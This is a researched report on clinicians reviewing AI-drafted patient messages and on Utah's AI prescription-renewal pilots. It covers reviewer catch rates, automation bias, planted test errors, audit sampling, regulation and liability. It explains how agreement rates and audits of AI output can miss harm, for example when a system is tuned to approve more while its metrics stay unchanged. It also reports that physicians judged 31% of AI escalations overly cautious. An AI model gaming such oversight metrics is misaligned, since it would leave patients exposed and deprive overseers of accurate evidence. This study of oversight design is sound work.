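In the earlier example with 75 harmful omissions and 25 visible errors, one reviewer caught 20% of the omissions and 80% of the visible errors, or 35 in total. Two such reviewers would catch 51, fewer than the 58 expected if the second caught 35% of whatever the first missed. The second reviewer may also relax after seeing a colleague's approval. If each reviewer would normally catch a third of errors, but seeing the approval lowered the second's rate to 15%, the pair would catch 43% instead of 56%.

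Two reviewers could read each draft, as two radiologists read each mammogram under the standard procedure in the Swedish trial described earlier. At one minute per draft, the second reading would add nearly 17 hours of work per 1,000 drafts, so a clinic could reserve it for drafts that recommend a drug or tell a patient with symptoms to wait. The second reviewer could also have different knowledge from the first. For example, a pharmacist is more likely than another busy physician to think of warfarin when reading Daniel's draft. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first reviewer's decision beforehand.

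### What an error checker adds

An error checker costs much less than a second reviewer. Its benefit depends on how reviewers respond to its flags and to the drafts it doesn't flag.

Suppose 100 drafts contain harmful errors and the checker flags 60 of them. If reviewers correct every flagged draft and still catch a third of the other 40, they stop about 73 in total:

1 − (1 − 0.60) × (1 − ⅓) = 73%

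This assumes that reviewers are as careful with unflagged drafts as they were before the checker arrived. In the eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers, sensitivity for cancers that the AI failed to mark fell by almost half. The same proportional fall would take a reviewer's catch rate from a third to about 18%. Suppose it falls to 15%, and reviewers catch 90% of the flagged drafts:

0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 15% = 60%

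This is still far better than a third, but a weaker checker could make review worse than having no checker. If reviewers respond the same way, a checker that flags only 20% of harmful drafts gives a total of 30% caught. The checker would need to flag about 24% to break even.

| Of 100 harmful drafts | Flagged | Flagged and caught | Unflagged but caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
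| Reviewers fix every flagged draft and stay careful with the rest | 60 | 60 | 13 | 73 |
| Reviewers catch 90% of flagged drafts and 15% of the rest | 60 | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Reviewers catch 50% of flagged drafts and 15% of the rest | 60 | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Checker shares the drafting AI's errors, reviewers catch 90% and 15% | 40 | 36 | 9 | 45 |

The row with 50% shows what could happen if false alarms wear reviewers down. Stanford's checker flagged about a fifth of ordinary drafts, and it was wrong about more than half of the specific errors it named. If a checker flags 2,000 of 10,000 drafts, and 60 of the flagged drafts are harmful, only 3% of its flags are on harmful drafts. Reviewers who have dismissed 30 flags in a row may not read the next one carefully.

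The last row assumes that the drafting AI and the checker tend to make the same mistakes. If both use the same model, the checker may pass the drafting AI's toothpaste explanation for Ruth's lips. Different models can also make the same mistake if both get the same incomplete record. If Daniel's warfarin came from another hospital and isn't on his medication list, neither model has the information needed to flag ibuprofen as dangerous for him.

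In the table, half of the 100 harmful errors are of this shared kind. The checker flags only 20% of them and 60% of the others, so it flags 40 errors in total instead of 60. Reviewers then catch 45. A vendor that tested its checker on another model's drafts could accurately report a 60% flag rate, and the clinic could still get this result.

Reviewers can share the AI's weak points too. If a checker flags all 25 visible errors in the earlier example but only 35 of the 75 omissions, the 40 unflagged drafts all contain omissions, and reviewers catch 8 of them. Even if they fix every flagged draft, they correct 68 in total, rather than the 74 expected if reviewers and the checker missed errors independently.

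A clinic can make the two checks more independent by using a different model as the checker and giving it more of the record. It can also withhold the flags until reviewers finish editing, so that they can't use the absence of a flag as a reason to skim. Suppose reviewers correct a third of the harmful drafts unaided, the checker flags 60% of the rest, and reviewers correct 90% of those flagged. They would correct 69% in total, compared with 60% when the same checker reports first. Reviewers might still relax because they know a check is coming, and they would have to reopen flagged replies they thought were finished.

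### Planting test errors

These catch rates mean little for a particular clinic until it measures its own. Airport security has long had a way to do this. Screeners look at many harmless bags, so software adds images of fake threats and records whether they notice. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an early American system that could insert a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag or create an image of an entirely fake bag. The Federal Aviation Administration planned to use the results to judge security teams.

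Screeners also learn from the tests. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes systems that show a message when a screener finds a fake threat, misses one, or raises an alarm when the software hasn't added a fake threat.

Biro's team measured physicians once, using errors planted in simulated messages. To measure reviewers continuously, a clinic could add fictional messages with faulty drafts to the live queue. When the reviewer presses "send", the software would intercept the reply and explain the error. Using fictional patients is safer than inserting errors into real patients' drafts, which could reach those patients if the software failed. But each fictional patient needs a convincing chart, because reviewers who open an empty one will recognize the test, while those who never look will take the message for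 a real one.

Tests should include missed emergencies and drugs that conflict with the patient's record, because reviewers tested mostly on misspelled names will learn to proofread. A clinic should tell staff in advance that tests will appear and be careful about punishing misses, since frightened reviewers might rewrite every draft or spend their effort guessing which patients are fake.

Tests can measure a clinic's overall catch rate much faster than an individual reviewer's. Suppose each reviewer handles 100 real drafts and two test drafts a week. After four weeks, a reviewer who has caught three of eight tests could have a true catch rate anywhere from 9% to 76%. Twenty reviewers would have seen 160 tests, and if they caught a third, the plausible range for the group would be about 26% to 41%, or somewhat wider if reviewers differ a lot.

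Making errors common enough to sustain reviewers' attention takes more tests. If 1% of real drafts are harmful, adding two tests per 100 drafts raises the harmful share of the queue only to about 3%. In the laboratory searches described earlier, people's miss rate roughly halved when one picture in ten contained a target instead of one in 100. To reach one in ten, the clinic would have to add 100 tests to every 1,000 real drafts. Reviewing those tests would take more than four hours at two and a half minutes each, and the effect may not carry over from pictures to messages.

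The EU also limits airport screeners to 20 minutes at a time inspecting X-ray images, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, although researchers know little about how performance changes over a session. A clinic could use its own test results to check whether reviewers miss more errors late in a shift.

The same tests could show whether a new design works. Suppose a clinic gives half of its 20 reviewers the required safety question and wants to detect a rise in the catch rate from a third to a half. It would need about 136 tests in each group, which would take seven weeks if each reviewer got two tests a week. It would take longer if a few reviewers account for most of the misses.

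## When review can be relaxed, and how to audit what is no longer reviewed

If one in 10,000 AI drafts were harmful, reviewers who spent a minute on each draft would work about 167 hours for every harmful one they had a chance to stop. A health service in that position will want to review less, but it first has to establish that harmful errors are that rare, and afterwards it has to notice if they become more common.

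The best-documented attempt to relax review is in Utah, where the state lets several companies' AI systems handle prescriptions while physician review shrinks in stages. The first pilots cover renewals, which are an easier case than a queue of free-text messages. A renewal system either approves a request or passes it to a person, so a reviewer can simply agree or disagree with the decision. A reply to a patient is harder to judge because it can be partly right and can contain any of the 59 types of error on Stanford's list.

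### The Doctronic contract

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Its first clinical pilot was with Doctronic, a telehealth company. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Both sides signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft, and the service opened in January 2026.

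To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software looks for a newer version of the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. A chatbot then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies and symptoms. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. It escalates the case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the patient may have a complication from the drug. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The service covers about 190 drugs, including lisinopril, so Ruth could have used it for her refill.

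The contract divides physician review into three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it gives no number the company must reach before moving on.

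Public accounts of these phases differ. Two from January 2026, the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) and MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, described physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, whereas the signed contract specifies 250 patients in total. The state later adopted the stricter version. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

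Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but under the signed contract, physicians would review all of them. For 1,000 patients with one renewal each, that would mean 100 reviews under the article's description and 1,000 under the contract. The state should say which is correct before the phase begins.

### Pass marks in the other pilots

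Legion Health's pilot is narrower and sets numerical thresholds for physicians' agreement with the AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI renews only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, and can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. Physicians review the first 250 requests before anything goes to a pharmacy, and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions are sent, and must agree more than 99% of the time. After that, they check a random sample each month. Automated renewal stops for suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy, signs of mania or a patient's request for a person.

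Newer pilots go beyond renewals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams and gels to adults who may never have used them. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the cases daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

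The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a somewhat different scheme for pilots of this kind. Two independent physicians must approve each early prescription. A company can apply to move to the next stage only after at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases". In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of cases each month. A severe adverse event pauses the AI's authority to act alone and restores full physician review.

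An AI that starts treatment must reach 95% agreement, while one that renews antidepressants must exceed 98%. These rates aren't comparable, because two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams for the same patient. The rule against missed hard stops probably protects patients more than either threshold.

### Early results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report percentages without the number of cases, so the table shows them as counts out of a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

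| Of 1,000 requests | Number |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72%) | 720 |
| First physician agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
| First or second physician agreed (97%) | 698 |
| Neither agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated to a physician (28%) | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation (69% of these) | 193 |
| Physician called it overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

The 97% is less reassuring than it looks, because the state counted a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. The second physician seems to have read only the cases in which the first wanted more information, so the second reading could only raise the figure. Suppose second physicians, like the first, would have objected to 9% of all the recommended renewals. A single physician would then have approved 91% of them, both physicians about 85%, and at least one of the two 97%. A company could report any of these three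 figures as its agreement rate.

According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, so some of the 9% disagreement is probably ordinary difference of opinion. But two physicians who read the same chatbot interview can also agree because both are missing the same fact.

TechTarget reports that the physicians who disagreed wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A memo by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) explains that the AI often lacks this information because Surescripts contains dispensed prescriptions but can't be relied on for blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or notes from a recent hospital stay.

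The office considered requiring Doctronic to get each patient's health record or arrange a free video visit. It recommended only that the company encourage either option and note why patients decline, because a strict rule could shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. It also argued that the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most. The inclusion of metformin, a diabetes drug, weakens that argument, because the same memo gives kidney tests for patients on metformin as an example of what the dispensing data lack.

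The memo proposes tighter rules for riskier drugs. For instance, the chatbot would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and any "yes" would go to a physician. The office has since removed the heart rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from Doctronic's list.

### The dispute over the pilot

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. It argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical decision about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

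The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and the state invited the board to look at agreement and escalation rates as they came in.

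This answers the board's concern about phase one, provided that the reviewing physicians catch the AI's mistakes, but not the concern about the later phases, when the prescription goes out before review. The board compared the AI with careful practice, but ordinary practice is often hastier. The office's memo points out that clinicians in many clinics approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. The useful comparison is between harmful renewals by the AI and those in an ordinary clinic, but neither side produced a figure for either.

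The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June, urging it to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. It argued that agreement rates alone don't establish this and that reviewers may trust the AI too much. It wants evaluations to measure agreement and also look for clinically significant problems that the AI misses. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also objected to treating renewals as low-risk paperwork.

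The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News on 6 July, said that physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic refill and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. In October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that Utah had added three pilots that could eventually run without human review. Nolla's pilot had started, but August AI's pilot for refills and Expect Fitness's for pelvic floor exercises had not.

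Doctronic's original term ended in October 2026, and the office says any continuation needs a new decision. As of December 2026, public documents don't make clear whether the state has extended the pilot or let any group of drugs enter phase two.

### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find nothing harmful. If the true rate of harmful renewals is *p*, the chance of 250 clean ones in a row is

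(1 − *p*)^250

If 1.2% of renewals were harmful, a sample of 250 would contain no harmful ones about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, 250 clean cases therefore can't rule out a rate as high as 1.2%, or 120 harmful renewals in every 10,000. In general, after *n* clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

| Clean cases in a row | Rate that is still possible |
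|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Doctronic's first two phases together cover 1,250 patients. Even if none of these cases was harmful, the underlying rate of harmful cases could still be about 1 in 400.

The table also assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful renewal. If they recognize only a third, as the physicians in Biro's simulation did with planted errors, then finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of harmful renewals as high as about 3.6%.

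The change to 250 prescriptions per drug group matters because of the same arithmetic. Under the original contract, 250 patients with one renewal each would have provided little more than one case per drug. If ten of them had been taking blood thinners and all ten renewals were sound, the harmful rate for blood thinners could still have been as high as 26%. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so if the state uses those as its groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances. Reviewing 250 per group is a much better test, but it is still a small sample for a group in which one mistake can cause a fatal bleed.

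Legion's bars are less strict than they look. More than 98% agreement on 250 requests means at most four disagreements. Five disagreements would be exactly 98% agreement, which fails. That result would be compatible with a true disagreement rate from about 0.7% to 4.6%. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still pass about 13% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% would fail about 11% of the time.

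The second bar is harder to pass by luck, because it allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000, and a system with a true disagreement rate of 2% would almost never have so few. However, the AI has already sent those 1,000 prescriptions to pharmacies by the time the result is known.

The strength of a "no missed hard stops" result depends on how many hard stops came up. If 20 of several hundred acne patients were pregnant or met some other exclusion, and the software stopped all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of such patients in future. Waiting for more of these patients would take a long time, so the company could instead run 300 simulated patients who each meet an exclusion, with varied wording and irrelevant details added. If the software stopped all 300, the upper limit would fall to about 1% for patients like those simulated. Real patients may still describe themselves in ways the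 simulations did not cover.

All of these limits assume that later patients resemble the early ones. The first people to try an AI refill service may be younger or healthier than later patients. Some patients renew several drugs at once, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. One misunderstanding about a patient could affect all of that patient's renewals.

### Why agreement is not safety

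Automation bias and inattention raise the agreement rate, so a careless reviewer can help an AI pass. Suppose an AI approves 1,000 renewals, 20 of them harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmful renewals stopped | Sound renewals questioned | Agreement rate | Harmful renewals sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 18 | 12 | 97.0% | 2 |
| Hurried | 6 | 2 | 99.2% | 14 |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20 |

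With a 99% bar, an AI that would fail under a careful reviewer can pass under a hurried one. A company that employs its own reviewers therefore has a reason not to encourage careful review, even if nobody intends this. Doctronic's own physicians produced its early results, and the state has since begun an independent review.

A better test hides the software's recommendation until the physician has read the interview and the record and decided whether to renew. The software then compares the two answers. If approved and escalated cases arrive in separate lists, reviewers can infer the recommendation, so the service has to mix them. It could hide the recommendation for a random tenth of cases and show it for the rest. If agreement is 99% when reviewers can see the recommendation and 93% when they can't, a good part of the higher figure is probably deference.

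Hiding the AI's decision from reviewers doesn't help when the interview is incomplete. Suppose Ruth asks the chatbot to renew her lisinopril. It asks about new side effects, and she says she has none because she blames her toothpaste for her swollen lips. The AI approves the renewal. Two physicians who read the interview without seeing the AI's decision also approve it, so Ruth gets 90 more days of the drug that is causing the swelling and may be closing her airway.

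To find errors like this, auditors need information that the AI didn't have. They could get the patient's full health record, or phone a random sample of patients a few days later and ask open questions. Calling 50 patients a month for ten minutes each would take a little over eight hours. The sample is small, but the calls would test the chatbot's interviews, which rereading transcripts can't do.

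An agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, says that the cases where physicians and the AI disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Rating disagreements by risk is good practice, but the ratings cover only cases where a physician objected, so they can't include a danger that the physician and the AI both missed.

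### Auditing the cases nobody escalated

The AI's needless escalations are easy to count because a physician sees each one and can judge it overly cautious. Missed escalations are among the cases the AI approved. Physicians may catch them while they review everything, but once review is relaxed, nobody looks at most approved cases. A service that then studies only its escalated cases can't tell how many it missed.

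The remedy is to audit a random sample of approved cases. In the notional 1,000 requests from the Doctronic results, the AI approved 720 and escalated 280. If physicians agreed with 193 of the escalations, and auditors read 100 of the approvals and found one that should have been escalated, that would suggest about seven missed escalations among all 720. The AI's estimated sensitivity would then be 193 out of 200, or about 96%.

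Sensitivity can't be calculated without the sample, but one finding in 100 is weak evidence. The true share could be anywhere from nearly zero to 5.4%. At 5.4%, there would be 39 missed escalations and a sensitivity of 83%.

Rare harm is even harder to find. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month in phase three, physicians review 5% or 10% of them, and one in 1,000 is harmful.

| Renewals reviewed each month | Chance of finding a harmful one in a month | In a year | In a year, if reviewers recognize a third |
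|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 45% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 70% | 33% |

About 12 patients a year would get a harmful renewal. Even with the larger sample and perfect reviewers, the audits would have a 30% chance of finding none of these in a whole year. A run of clean monthly audits would therefore be very little evidence that the renewals were safe.

A percentage is also a poor way to set the size of an audit, because the audit's precision depends almost entirely on how many cases the auditors read. At 10%, a small service with 200 renewals would read only 20 and learn almost nothing, while a large one with 50,000 would read 5,000, which may be more than it needs. A service should base the number on the rate of harm it wants to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 renewals, auditors must read about 3,000, whether that takes a month or five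 years.

Auditors can find more errors per hour by reading more of the risky cases. Suppose an AI approves 10,000 prescription renewals a year, and 8 of the 10 harmful ones are among the 1,000 for blood thinners and other high-risk drugs. A random audit of 1,000 renewals would include one harmful case on average. If the auditors instead read 800 of the high-risk renewals and 200 of the others, they would find about six harmful cases.

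They still need the other 200, which are low-risk renewals. Ruth's would be in this group, since lisinopril is a common drug that most people take without trouble. To estimate the overall rate, the auditors also have to weight the two groups, because each of the 200 represents 45 renewals (9,000 / 200) and each of the 800 represents only 1.25. If they found one harmful case among the 200, they would estimate about 45 in the year, with a very wide margin of error.

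Timing matters if the audit is also meant to protect the patients in the sample. By the time of a monthly audit, a patient may already have taken the wrong tablets for four weeks. Nolla's daily reviews can catch a mistake sooner than Doctronic's monthly ones, although a mistake with an acne cream is far less dangerous than one with a blood thinner.

### What else to track

Reviewers' decisions are only one sign of trouble, and some harms will show up elsewhere first.

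**Outcomes.** A service can compare rates of emergency visits, hospital stays and stopped drugs in the weeks after an AI renewal with the rates among similar patients who renewed through a clinic. Without a comparison group, the counts mean little because people who take heart drugs go to hospital fairly often anyway. Doctronic's contract requires it to report bad outcomes "of which [it] becomes aware", which may be few. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that nobody alerts the original prescriber when the AI renews a drug, although the renewal appears in Surescripts, so the doctor most likely to recognize a harm may not know that the AI was involved. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so this doesn't show what the AI would do alone.

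**Complaints and requests for a person.** Patients can complain to the office, and both patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician. From phase two, the contract requires Doctronic to track how often they do so. Pharmacists' requests are especially useful because pharmacists may know the patient and have their own dispensing records. If they make fewer requests, the AI could have improved or they could have stopped checking, so it is worth asking a few of them why.

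In a message queue, the closest equivalent to an agreement rate is the share of drafts that clinicians send unedited. If one reviewer's share climbs from 30% to 70% with no change to the model, that reviewer is probably reading less. If everyone's share jumps in the week after an update, the drafts may simply be better. A clinic can distinguish the two by planting test errors, because the catch rate should fall if reviewers are skimming but shouldn't fall much if the drafts have improved. A clinic that wants to let some replies go out unreviewed, such as answers about parking, should never use the unedited share as its evidence that those replies are safe.

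The Doctronic contract calls for regularly updating the AI and training it on outcomes, so the system that reaches phase three will differ somewhat from the one physicians checked in phase one. Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar quoted by TechTarget, calls a related danger "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool after adoption without facing the original scrutiny. Doctronic also hopes to add drugs, including injectable ones.

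An agreement rate can easily hide the effect of a change, as an adjustment planned at Doctronic shows. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, in response to the overly cautious escalations. The state's office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Suppose that, per 1,000 requests, the new setting approves all 87 needlessly escalated cases and also 10 of the 193 that needed a physician. If first physicians objected to all ten, they would agree with 742 of 817 approvals, or 91%, the same as before. The share of escalations that physicians call overly cautious would fall from 31% to zero. Both figures would look fine, even though ten more requests in every 1,000 would be approved when they should have gone to a physician.

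To catch this, a service can keep a set of old cases and run each new version on them before release. If the new version decides 97 of 1,000 cases differently, physicians need to read only those 97 to find the ten. Rerunning old cases can't reveal mistakes that both versions make or changes in the questions the chatbot asks, so after any large change, physicians should again review advice before it is issued for a period.

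The service also needs a rule for restoring full review, written before anyone has a reason to argue about it. Utah's rule for the newer pilots takes effect when somebody reports a severe event. Audit results can serve as a second trigger. Suppose a service reads 100 random renewals a month and restores full review whenever it finds two harmful ones. If 1 in 1,000 renewals were harmful, this would cause a false alarm in only about one month in 200. But if an update raised the rate twentyfold, to 2%, the service would miss the change in about two months out of five. With a trigger of one harmful case, it would miss the change in only about one month in seven, but would have roughly one false alarm a year at the original rate.

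## Who answers for a reviewed message, and what patients are told

If the reviewer approves the ibuprofen and Daniel has a serious bleed, a court or licensing board may have to decide who was at fault. Besides the reviewer, that could include the vendor that built the drafting tool and the health system that bought it, chose which parts of the record it gets and decided how much time reviewers have. The law is much clearer about the reviewer's responsibility than about anyone else's.

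### What approval means for the clinician

Physicians in California may use AI but must still meet the standard of care, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). That standard is the skill and care that reasonably careful physicians ordinarily use in similar circumstances. An AI can't hold a licence or practise medicine, so a physician who approves a draft adopts its advice, and the board would presumably judge that advice much as if the physician had written it.

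In Daniel's case, experts would have to say whether a careful physician would have checked his medications before recommending a painkiller. Most would probably say yes. The standard is harder to apply when most reviewers miss the same error, as they did in Biro's simulation. The reviewer's lawyer could argue that an ordinary physician would have missed it too. Daniel's lawyer could answer that the standard is what a careful physician would do, even if most physicians are too hurried to do it.

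Inbox logs may matter in deciding who answers for a reviewed message. Researchers in San Diego used such logs to time reading, and a lawyer could use them to show that a draft was on the screen for only four seconds.

### California's notice and its exemption

Since January 2025, the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) has required hospitals and clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, and to explain how to reach a person. In a letter or portal message, the notice goes at the top. Messages about appointments or bills don't need one.

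Under California Health and Safety Code § 1339.75, a clinic can leave out both the notice and the contact instructions if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption while the bill was under debate, according to the Medical Board of California (2024).

The law defines "health care provider" but not "read and reviewed", and it doesn't set a minimum reading time or require the reviewer to open the patient's record. A physician seems to qualify whether they read Daniel's draft in five seconds or check it against his medication list. A physician who clicks "send" without reading the draft doesn't qualify, but the patient would have no way of knowing.

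The exemption covers nearly every reply in an ordinary draft queue. In the earlier example, 67 harmful replies in 10,000 got past reviewers, and all 67 could legally reach patients without a notice if the reviewers had read them. The exemption gives health systems a reason to keep a licensed person in the queue, which is probably good for patients, but no reason to give that person time to read carefully.

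A newer law, AB 1979, was enacted on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). It requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when decision software informs a patient's care. Facilities also may not let AI independently perform a function that legally requires a licence, which would presumably rule out unreviewed renewals like those planned in Utah. The law exempts communication that involves no professional judgement, such as an automatic message about an update to a health record.

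An earlier version of the law barred clinical decisions based solely on the software's output and required a professional to exercise judgement when approving them. Legislators removed that language, which would have mattered most to a review queue, and the final law protects only the professional's ability to exercise judgement. A reviewer who approves every draft unread still has that ability, but a health system that demanded 300 approvals an hour would have more trouble showing that its reviewers could exercise judgement.

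### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the system's output. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric identification, so it doesn't require a second reader in health care.

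According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, none of this applies until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

Whether the article will cover patient messaging depends on what the software does. Annex III doesn't list replies to patients, but it does list emergency triage, so software that picks out urgent portal messages might count as high-risk. A drafting tool could also be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. A tool that only helps a clinician word a reply probably falls outside both groups.

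Even where the article applies, awareness of automation bias may not help much, since wrong suggestions misled even physicians with training in AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the act's focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In a message queue, the hospital controls much of that context because it decides how many drafts a nurse must clear in a given time.

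### When US regulators leave the checking to clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress exempted certain software that supports clinicians' decisions, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current, nonbinding reading of that exemption. The software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
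- It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

For the last condition, the FDA recommends that the software identify its inputs and sources, describe how developers tested it, and point out missing data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check, and the agency also cites automation bias. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients doesn't qualify for the exemption either.

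The guidance has no example of a drafted portal reply. The nearest example is software that gathers possible care instructions and medication needs to help a professional assemble discharge papers. The FDA doesn't treat that software as a device if the professional can review the basis for its output. A drafting tool could fit that description, but Daniel's draft fits it poorly because it tells him to take ibuprofen without citing a source or listing the records the model received. If the FDA treated that instruction as a recommendation to the reviewer, the tool might fail the fourth condition.

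Software that flags urgent messages may be closer to a regulated device than software that drafts replies. The FDA counts software as a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke, and alerts a professional. A program that scans portal messages for signs of stroke and flags them does something very similar.

The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to run usability tests, but it sets no minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch. A tool can therefore be exempt from device regulation because clinicians are able to check its output, even if most clinicians don't check it.

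### Whether the reviewer should take the blame

One argument for holding the reviewer responsible is that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. A reviewer who couldn't be blamed for Daniel's bleed would have less reason to open his record. The reviewer is also the last person who can stop the reply. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), a letter from a coalition of hospitals, physicians and health plans, relies on this division of roles in assuring senators that clinicians "retain full oversight and responsibility".

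Critics object that employers and vendors can set reviewers up to fail and then blame them. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, arguing for a California bill, says in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) that employers press health workers to defer to AI, and that the workers then risk professional and legal blame when its advice is wrong. The bill's co-sponsor argues in the California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026) that developers and health facilities should also be answerable for harm.

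AB 2575 would have barred vendors and health facilities from arguing that a clinician's failure to correct a bad draft broke the link between their own conduct and the harm, a legal defence called superseding cause. They could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault.

Suppose a jury puts Daniel's damages at $1 million and finds the reviewer 50% at fault, the health system 30% and the vendor 20%. The vendor owes $200,000 if each pays its share, but nothing if it wins on superseding cause. That defence helps a health system less when the reviewer is its employee, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence.

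The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, joined the hospitals in opposing the bill. In a letter, the coalition objected that an employer could face liability for disciplining a worker who had wrongly overridden the software. Committee members at the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, worried that an early version might shield employees from all professional accountability. Legislators then added a requirement that workers still meet the standard of care.

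Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters (2026), the same day AB 1979 became law. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, and that the two vetoed bills would have protected health care workers.

Vendors can still try the defence after the veto, but it may not work. Courts generally ask whether the later mistake was foreseeable, and a vendor would struggle to argue that a missed error was unforeseeable now that Biro's results are public. California also bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

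Both sides of this dispute are partly right, because different people could have prevented different errors. The table shows where responsibility could sensibly fall in four versions of Daniel's case, though a court might assign it differently.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Warfarin was on his list, and the reviewer had time to look but didn't | The reviewer |
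| Warfarin was on his list, but the reviewer had 15 seconds per draft | The health system |
| An update made the tool recommend ibuprofen more often, and the vendor told nobody | The vendor |
| Another hospital prescribed the warfarin, and nobody asked him what he takes | The reviewer by asking, or the health system by requiring the question |

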